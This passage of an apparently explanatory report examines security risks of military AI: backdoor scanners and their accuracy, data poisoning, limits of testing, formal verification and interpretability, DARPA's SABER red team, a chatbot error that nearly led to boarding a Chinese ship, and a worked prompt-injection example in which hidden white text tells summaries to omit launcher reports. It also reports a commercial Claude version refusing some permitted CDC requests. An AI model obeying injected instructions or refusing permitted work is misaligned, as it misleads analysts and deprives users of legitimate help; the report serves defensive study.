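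The teams scored scanners by ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. One team's scanner for object detectors scored 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in a harder round with more varied models. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while several older scanners averaged 50 hours.

About half of the test models had backdoors, but a ministry would expect far fewer. If it scanned 200 models, one of them backdoored, with a scanner that wrongly flags 6% of clean ones, it would get about 12 false alarms. A team of engineers could investigate that many, but they might struggle to show that the 12 models have no planted backdoor, because clean models also pick up accidental shortcuts that an enemy could exploit in the same way. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans.

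The results for language models are harder to interpret. Four teams' scanners scored a perfect 1.00 on models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, but the worst of the four did about as well as guessing on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Scanners for an older type of question-answering model lost much less accuracy in a similar test. An enemy might well settle for a less reliable backdoor, since a triangle that hid six launchers in ten would still be worth painting on all of them.

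Finding a backdoor also doesn't remove it. One team retrained language models with reconstructed triggers and cut the backdoors' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%, but Reese and colleagues say nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model. They also say today's largest language models make traditional scanning methods obsolete. The programme didn't test models with more than about 7 billion weights.

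### False information fed to a sound model

An enemy can also leave the training data alone and corrupt what the model reads in use. This matters most for decision-support systems, which combine information from many sources to help commanders and analysts. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the dilemma. These systems usually work better with more data, so armies have a reason to mix their own sensor and intelligence reports with commercial and public information. But every extra source is another way in for forged documents and synthetic images. (Prompt injection, where the planted text contains instructions, uses the same opening.)

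An enemy that wants a convoy to look like a missile unit could post AI-generated photographs of launchers under several names and leak a forged fuel order for the same road. A machine learning system then reports that independent sources agree, and an analyst who searches the web to check finds the same photographs. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls this a shared distortion, in which people and machines reason from the same corrupted material.

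Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report that, during the 2026 war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

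Homeland Security News Wire uses the case to illustrate the risk of mixing sources, but Ynet mentions no tampering, and the error seems to have been the chatbot's own. The officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the material, but a forgery might have been harder to catch because a good forged manifest would have supported the false conclusion.

### Whether an attacker could count on it

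The main reason to doubt that enemies will rely on backdoors is that backdoors require early access and a lot of luck. An attacker who poisons a foundation model in 2026 has to hope that the drone's maker chooses that model, that the backdoor survives fine-tuning and every later update, and that a white triangle is still useful when war comes. Souly and colleagues saw backdoors weaken under further clean training, which supports this objection. The attacker also can't easily check that the backdoor works without getting hold of the drone's detector. A net over the launcher is cheap by comparison, and its owner can test it immediately.

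The objection is strongest against poisoned data scattered on the web. It is weaker against insiders, because a labeller who stays with the contractor can poison every new batch, and a dishonest engineer at the manufacturer can test the backdoor on the real model. Both are conventional espionage, and states have run long espionage operations before. The attacker may also need little technical knowledge, since Cinà and colleagues note that the simple sticker attack requires knowing almost nothing about the model.

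The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* concludes that existing practices such as access controls, monitoring and encryption could deal with many of the risks to AI data, but not with poisoned training data or backdoors in neural networks. Encryption, for example, helps keep spies from reading training data but doesn't remove poisoned images already in it. The paper's conclusion is narrower than Kunertova's claim, made for the same think tank, that military AI adds nothing new in kind.

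There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military model. Hershkovitz writes in a report that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but the report's four main cases are all civilian. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to write offensive messages in 2016; work on tampering with Wikipedia and a large image collection; a Russian-linked network that plants propaganda where language models may pick it up; and a study on dosing a blood thinner. The report's military scenarios are plausible but hypothetical.

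States are at least discussing the idea. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a country that had planted a backdoor would keep it secret and save it for a war. Until then, the poisoned detector would still find launchers as well as a clean one.

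## Opacity and the limits of testing

A detector with a hidden backdoor can pass its tests because nobody can read its weights and see what it will do. Even when a model has no backdoor, engineers often can't tell why it gave an answer or what it will do with a new picture, so a ministry can't approve the drone's detector the way it approves the rest of the drone's software.

### Tracing software back to its requirements

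Civil aviation has a well-developed method for approving software whose failure could kill people, and many military aircraft programmes use it too. Its standard, DO-178C, requires the developer to link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to tests of that code. Suppose the drone must turn for home if it loses radio contact for 10 seconds. A designer turns this into a detailed rule about a timer, a programmer writes code to start and check the timer, and a tester cuts radio contact for 9 seconds and then for 11. An auditor can trace the requirement forward to check that somebody tested it, or trace a line of code back to find out why it exists.

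In a learned model, no specific lines of code implement the requirement to find a truck partly covered by a net. Training spreads that ability over millions of weights, which also help the model recognise buses. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, similarly states that people can't directly understand a learned model's design or trace it to what the system is supposed to do.

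*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study that called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that repeating a test can't verify a model whose output varies. That applies to many chatbots, but the drone's frozen detector will normally draw the same boxes on the same picture. Testing it is still difficult because a correct answer on one picture guarantees very little about the answer on the next.

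Part of the usual assurance process for airborne software still applies to machine learning. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) uses the example of a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. The engineers write requirements for the model's operating conditions, performance, stability and robustness. They then convert the trained model into C code and apply the DO-178C process to that code. This can show that the on-board computer does the model's arithmetic correctly, but the evidence that the model estimates weight accurately still has to come from tests.

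SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine-learning components in aviation. Their cautious draft covers only models that finish learning before delivery, and it excludes software at the two most critical of aviation's five software levels. It also leaves out information security, so it would not help the ministry counter deception such as an enemy's tarpaulin. The two bodies had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December for both the standard and a separate report on information security.

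### How many trials are enough

Without a chain from requirement to code, the ministry has to rely more on trials. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough trials to push this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

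That is about 30,000 trials without a failure. A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 47,400.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 makes more sense for a rare and serious error, such as a weapon selecting a friendly vehicle, than for failing to find a truck. The drone's detector misses one vehicle in 20, and a test on 10,000 pictures is enough to measure that 5% miss rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

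The trials also have to be independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they may all show the same three trucks in the same field. The ministry would need closer to 30,000 separate scenes. Because retraining changes many weights at once, the ministry could not simply carry the result over to the next version.

Conventional software would fare no better if trials were the only evidence. Civil aviation rules set a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate in trials would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Regulators accept conventional software anyway because they can inspect its requirements, code and tests. Inspecting a learned model gives them much less evidence to make up for the limits of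 testing.

### Average and worst-case performance

The figure of 30,000 holds only if the scenes in use resemble those in the trials. Snow is enough to break that assumption, and an enemy will break it on purpose. Let F(x) be 1 if the detector fails on scene x and 0 if it succeeds. Trials estimate

average failure rate = average of F(x) over the scenes in P

where P is the mix of scenes in the trials. An enemy cares about

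worst case = maximum of F(x) over the scenes in S

where S contains every scene the enemy is able to create.

Even 30,000 trials would probably never include a roof pattern as rare as the white triangle in the backdoor example. If such a pattern always makes the detector miss a launcher, an army that discovers it and paints it on a fifth of its launchers will hide at least that fifth. The trials measured the detector's average performance correctly, but that average no longer applies once the enemy has made the pattern common. Similarly, KataGo was superhuman at Go on average but still vulnerable to an opponent that had searched for its weak point.

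Testers can also search for patterns that make the system fail. If they find one, they know the worst case is at least that bad. If they find none, a more patient enemy may still succeed, because only a proof can rule out a failure. Attackers later broke many of the defences that researchers had proposed against adversarial inputs.

### What formal verification can prove

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual definition of formal verification. A verifier has to show that

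for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a statement about the output, such as "the label is still truck". The alternative is to find a counterexample, an input in X for which the statement is false.

For the simple detector that adds up 10,000 weighted pixels, the proof is short. The truck picture scores 1.5, and changing every pixel by up to ε can lower the score by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × ε, or 100ε. The detector therefore still finds the truck under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.015.

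Real networks are harder to verify because many of their units replace negative numbers with zero, so a unit can switch on or off as the picture changes. A common method calculates the range of values each unit could take, through to the output. These ranges tend to be wider than the true ones. If the final range includes a wrong answer, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, and tries again. Thirty undecided units allow about a billion combinations, although good verifiers rule out most of them in bulk.

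Researchers compare neural network verification tools every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes what the tools had to prove about several of the same networks.

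| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input | Statement to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice stays within set limits for given ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | For example, the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5–40% |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
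| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when one pixel, several or all of them change |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a tool may run out of time before it reaches an answer. The two networks in the vision transformer test were deliberately made shallow and narrow to give the tools a chance. They got only about 60% of ordinary pictures right, so even a complete proof would have been little evidence that they were useful.

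The tools are improving, and people can now build them quickly. The runner-up among the 13 tools in 2026 took a Stony Brook University team two months to build with Anthropic's Claude Code.

A detector small enough for a drone may well have fewer than 138 million weights, so size alone might not rule out a proof. The ministry would still have to state mathematically what it wants proved. That is easy for "each pixel changes by at most 1/255", but nobody has a formula for every picture of a truck under a net. One test in the competition partly avoids this problem by using a second network to draw the scenes. This generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly across small ranges of five settings. The pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw.

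Computers also round numbers, which can undermine a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because the old tolerance for rounding could, in principle, let a proof and a counterexample to the same statement both count as correct.

### What researchers can learn from the weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations do. For a detector, one simple tool is a heat map of the pixels that most affected an answer. If the map highlights the snow around a tank rather than the tank, the ministry has found a fault that tests on snowy pictures would have missed. But heat maps can mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and found that some kinds of heat map hardly changed, so those maps can't have shown much of what the networks had learned.

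Newer methods look for features and the chains of calculation that connect them, mostly in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and warns that they explain only part of a model's behaviour. In its hypothetical example, analysts examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, but one could still exist in the other 70%. The paper recommends that analysts report how much of the model they examined and say that they found no mechanism in that part, rather than that none exists.

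Even careful explanations of how a network works have needed correcting. Barez and colleagues describe a team that explained in 2023 how small networks had learned a kind of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered its own, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. A vehicle detector is much bigger than those networks, and its task is less well defined.

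Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* how researchers could know they hadn't missed something, and whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work it can check on current ones. Ordinary behavioural tests may not be enough either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

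An approving authority in 2026 can use interpretability to find particular faults and decide what to test next, but not to certify that a model has no hidden faults.

### DARPA's attempt to test systems under attack

The US defence research agency DARPA set up the SABER programme because it thought the armed forces had little ability to test how deployed AI systems would perform against an enemy. DARPA's *SABER* page says the security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown", but acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated attacks on them in operational settings. The programme's premise therefore supports both concern about untested systems and RAND's doubts about whether the attacks would work in the field.

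In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) sets out the plan for a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. The team can combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and radio interference. It spends nine months trying to lower the average speed of a driverless ground vehicle and nine months trying to make a drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail, with four experiments in each period.

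Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness with

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that sum to 1. If a vehicle slows from 20 to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. With T = 0.5, C = 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2. The goal is to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments. But halving the time and cost would raise R to about 2.9 without slowing the vehicle any further, so a higher score need not mean the team has found a more serious vulnerability.

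The design fixes several weaknesses of earlier experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none, and will have to consider systems with several sensors. The programme covers small models like the drone's detector, not language models. It doesn't fund defences, although the red team will share its findings with the system's developers.

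BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first nine-month exercise, so counting from these awards, that exercise would end between about March and June 2027. The public may not learn much even then, because the exercises require security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

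Official reviews have found similar gaps. The National Academies' 2023 study for the US Air Force found that the service lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing systems that contain AI. Bastian says the Pentagon as a whole lacks proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, a suitable testing ground and adequate tools. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, one of SABER's partners is the Pentagon's operational testing office. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered that office to cut its staff by about half.

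In March 2026 the US Army asked industry for help with approving machine learning systems. It wants ways to detect poisoned data, certify training data and explain a model's outputs, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). It also wants a new acceptance standard for systems whose developers can't trace requirements to source code. Companies can submit ideas until March 2031, which suggests the Army doesn't expect a quick answer.

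### How operators respond to a system they can't see into

The analyst who checks the drone's boxes usually can't tell why the detector drew them, but has to decide how far to trust it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. An analyst who has come to rely on the boxes may likewise miss an unmarked launcher.

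People can also trust a system too little. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of an army training area, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it. So a convincing explanation from the drone's maker could increase the analyst's trust without improving the detector.

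Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, but a short course might do harm if it teaches people only enough to make them overconfident in AI. The study did not test trained analysts in combat, so it is better evidence that both errors occur than of how often they would occur in war.

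Faster decisions leave less time to catch false alarms and missed targets. At an American-led exercise in Morocco in 2026, an officer told CBS News for *AI warfare is here* (2026) that a decision had taken three minutes when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target. In an October test of driverless vehicles at Fort Knox, the operator received each detection as a cropped image, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. An operator can use such an image to reject a false alarm, but not to find a target the system missed.

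### Telling a malfunction from an attack

When conventional software fails, investigators can read the rules that caused the failure, but the drone's detector has no written rules to read. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot's classification criteria were written down, so the British board of inquiry could examine them, and it concluded that they were too broad.

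Suppose the drone normally misses 5 launchers in 100, and the army later learns that it missed 10 of 100 in one week. Even if the true miss rate were still 5%, chance alone would produce 10 or more misses in about one week in 35. Snow or new camouflage nets could also explain the increase. If it was an attack, investigators still have to find out where it happened. Bastian's diagram of a military AI system marks eight points of attack, from arranging scenes for the cameras that collect training data to placing a patch in front of the finished system. All except probing the model for information could directly cause the misses.

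Investigators who have the original picture and the exact weights can run the picture again and, if the detector misses the launcher again, digitally remove the tarpaulin. If the detector then finds the launcher, the tarpaulin probably caused the miss. They still wouldn't know whether the enemy designed the tarpaulin to fool the detector or just wanted to keep off the rain. The purpose of the tyres on Russian bombers is unclear in the same way. The investigators can also compare the drone's weights with the approved copy. A difference would expose tampering after approval, but the two would match if somebody had poisoned the training data beforehand.

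In a crisis, commanders may have to decide what happened before any of this work is finished. If the drone crashed behind enemy lines, investigators may have only what it transmitted. If it sent back only cropped pictures of its detections, they will have no picture from it of the launcher it missed.

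## Commercial language models in intelligence and command

Many American analysts can now ask a chatbot to read intelligence for them, for example to look in other sources for a launcher that a drone missed. Most of these chatbots run on foundation models that companies built for the general public, so the armed forces had no say in what went into them.

### How chatbots reached the Pentagon

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude model in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it used versions made for national security work, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Weapons makers also formed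 partnerships with AI companies. Anduril, which makes drones and defences against them, announced one with OpenAI in December 2024.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its whole workforce access to commercial language models. It at first offered only Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The companies that make ChatGPT and Grok both have defence contracts worth up to $200 million.

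About 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI at the start of 2025, some of them on models built by military laboratories. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to officials quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon also plans to put leading commercial models on its secret and top secret networks.

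OpenAI's military business largely involves unclassified documents in personnel, logistics and contracting, a person familiar with it told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Pentagon staff have built 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out several steps by itself, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create agents* (2026). One agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

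Some uses are much closer to combat. During the 2026 war with Iran, Air Force special operations troops used AI to produce secret-level versions of top secret intelligence within seconds so they could share it with drone operators, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). A mistake in producing those versions could reveal a source or remove a warning the operators need.

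### False statements in a standard report

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one, usually from among the likeliest. Training makes the model good at producing text that resembles its examples, and later training favours answers that people rate highly. Neither guarantees that a statement is true. A model that lacks the facts about a shipment can still produce a fluent sentence with a plausible cargo, supplier and purpose. Developers call such invented details hallucinations. Giving the model relevant documents helps, but it can still misread them or connect two unrelated ones.

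CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the war with Iran after a chatbot, asked about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, wrongly identified nuclear weapons parts. An analyst then used AI to put the finding into standard report form. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the finding and stopped the operation (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

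The story relies on four anonymous sources, two of whom said armed personnel were preparing to board. One called the intelligence report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the chatbot was wrong depends on the same sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, answered CNN's questions. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

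The error involved no enemy attack, but the report's familiar format hid where the finding had come from. Officers normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources behind a standard report. If the report had quoted the manifest line behind the finding, a reader might have caught the error before any aircraft took off.

People misread manifests too, and in this case the final check worked. Newer models are also less likely to invent facts, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. But the number of errors depends on how many questions people ask as well as on the error rate. If 500,000 people each ask one factual question a day, and one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error that the user misses, 50 such errors enter the department's work every day.

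CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the services had no joint guidelines for catching them. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### How prompt injection works

An enemy could cause a similar mistake on purpose. Suppose the drone's analyst asks an assistant to summarise the week's reports of launchers near a town. The assistant's software first collects material. On GenAI.mil, that material can include uploaded files, users' own documents and web pages, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

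The software then joins the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request, the drone's reports and the web pages into one long text, and the model calculates each new token from all of it. Developers put markers around the outside documents and train the model to ignore orders inside them. But the markers are also tokens in the same text, and ignoring those orders is a learned behaviour, which can fail like any other.

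The enemy has guessed that somebody will run this search, so it posts a page of local traffic news with a line hidden in white text on a white background. The line states that reports of launchers on the north road have been withdrawn and that summaries should leave them out. If the model follows this instruction, the analyst gets a summary that doesn't mention the north road, and the drone's report of the launchers stays unread in the files. The enemy does this without accessing the ministry's network.

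Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name. The standard remedy is for the program to send its own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Today's language models have no separate channel of this kind.

Prompt injection has worked on widely used products. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking a link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. A classified network with no outside connection would make it much harder to get stolen data out. It would do less to stop hidden instructions from making a model produce a false summary, because analysts bring public documents into such networks and the instructions would come in with them.

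### How often the attacks succeed

Anthropic published comparable figures for three leading models in November 2025, using a test built by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
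| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If every attempt on Claude had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after 100 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rate was 63%, so some tasks in the test must have been much harder to attack than others. The last column is more worrying for a ministry, because an enemy can post 100 different pages almost as easily as one. However, an enemy who can't see the summaries would not know which page had worked.

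The company that published these figures made the model that did best. The test used unusually strong attacks, so an ordinary malicious web page would probably succeed less often. All three companies have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different.

Developers have tried training models to resist injected instructions and adding filters to detect them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 such defences against prompt injection and related attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Defences against adversarial images had failed in the same way years earlier.

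Another approach is to limit what a deceived model can do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads outside documents but can't take actions. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

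That is a minor drawback for an agent that sends emails or orders spare parts. The defence helps the drone's analyst much less, because the harm is in the text of the summary. The model that reads the web pages could still leave out the north road without taking any forbidden action. The analyst would benefit more from a rule that the assistant must list every drone report separately, with a link to the original, and never merge the reports with web pages.

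Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. It advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had already called the weakness intrinsic to the technology in 2023. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST advise designers to assume that an attack is possible whenever a model processes material from untrusted sources.

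### The case against commercial base models

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that the problems with commercial foundation models begin before training. Buyers of military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system's development, and nobody can supply one for these models. Their developers collected much of the text from the web, where an enemy may have planted poisoned documents, and hired large numbers of people to label data and rate the models' answers. Any of those people could have deliberately misrated answers to make a model worse at a chosen subject.

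A military system built on a commercial language model is also exposed to every attack people have found on the public version. An enemy can practise on the commercial product for as long as it likes, then try the same inputs on the military one. According to Khlaaf and colleagues, the same attacks could bypass extra training or safeguards that a ministry adds. They also warn that models trained on personal data could help an enemy find and target people, since attackers can sometimes extract training data by asking the model questions.

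They conclude that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models. The US Navy's chief information officer had also advised against using commercial language models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

The point about traceability is hard to dispute, but the claim about attacks is overstated in places. For example, Khlaaf and colleagues write that attackers can always construct inputs that work on all existing foundation models. In a 2023 experiment by Andy Zou and colleagues, however, an attack designed on openly downloadable models worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. *Mind the Gap* draws on other people's research and tests no military system. Its main wartime examples are Israeli targeting programs used in Gaza, which the paper acknowledges are not foundation models.

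Separation has its own problems, some of which Khlaaf and colleagues accept. A military-only model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe its outputs might still extract data from it. It would also be vulnerable to prompt injection if it read outside documents. A ministry that trained a large model only on text it could trace would have far less text, so the model would probably be less capable.

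The Pentagon has tried something like this. James Mazol, a senior research official, described the department's earlier models as "homebrew", and they had few users compared with GenAI.mil. The growth since then doesn't by itself show that the new platform is better, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all staff to start using it as part of a drive for speed. But people who find an approved tool too weak may well paste their documents into a public one, which would be worse for security.

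The case for using leading models is stronger in open-ended work, such as comparing reports in several languages, because a weaker model would misread more of them. But more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the most capable models in the world when its defenses failed 92% of the time in the Gray Swan test.

For narrow tasks, a smaller model may be good enough. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that the department should choose models of the right size for each job, mainly because it is short of computing power. A small model is also cheaper to retest after a change. According to MeriTalk, the Army's Staff Sgt. Star chatbot answers recruiters' questions from a fixed collection of approved documents. An enemy would have to get a document approved before it could inject anything. Restricting the documents would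 protect a large commercial model just as well, but it isn't an option for an analyst whose job is to read what strangers post.

### What a supplier can do after the sale

A ministry that buys a commercial model also depends on the company that makes it. That dependence became a public dispute when the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over adding Claude to GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

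On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, which excluded it from national security systems.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, set out the technical case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The table compares these claims with the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

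| Supplier's power | The Pentagon's concern | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|
| To alter the model | Anthropic could change it during a war or hide a backdoor in it | A deployed model stays fixed. Any change means a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use |
| To restrict it | The contract rules out some lawful military uses | Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the contract and can't see what the military types |
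| To withdraw it | Anthropic could shut it down | Anthropic can't switch off a deployed model, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier |

The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on these points, and it dropped the claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. Tests on a new version might still miss a hidden behaviour, as they might with any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models.

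A model can also refuse tasks because of its training, even when the contract allows them. In 2025 a general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice. An army whose model refused a request during an attack might not have time to wait for a fix.

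The Pentagon's better argument concerns restrictions in the contract. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that the limits reflected what it knew about how its models fail. A ministry that disagrees with such limits can choose another supplier before it becomes dependent, and nobody in the case disputed its right to do so.

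The Pentagon cut off its own supply of Claude, giving its departments 180 days to remove it, but it kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Days before Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk, Hegseth also threatened to use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The continued use and the threat suggest that the military could not easily do without the model.

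### Conflicting rulings

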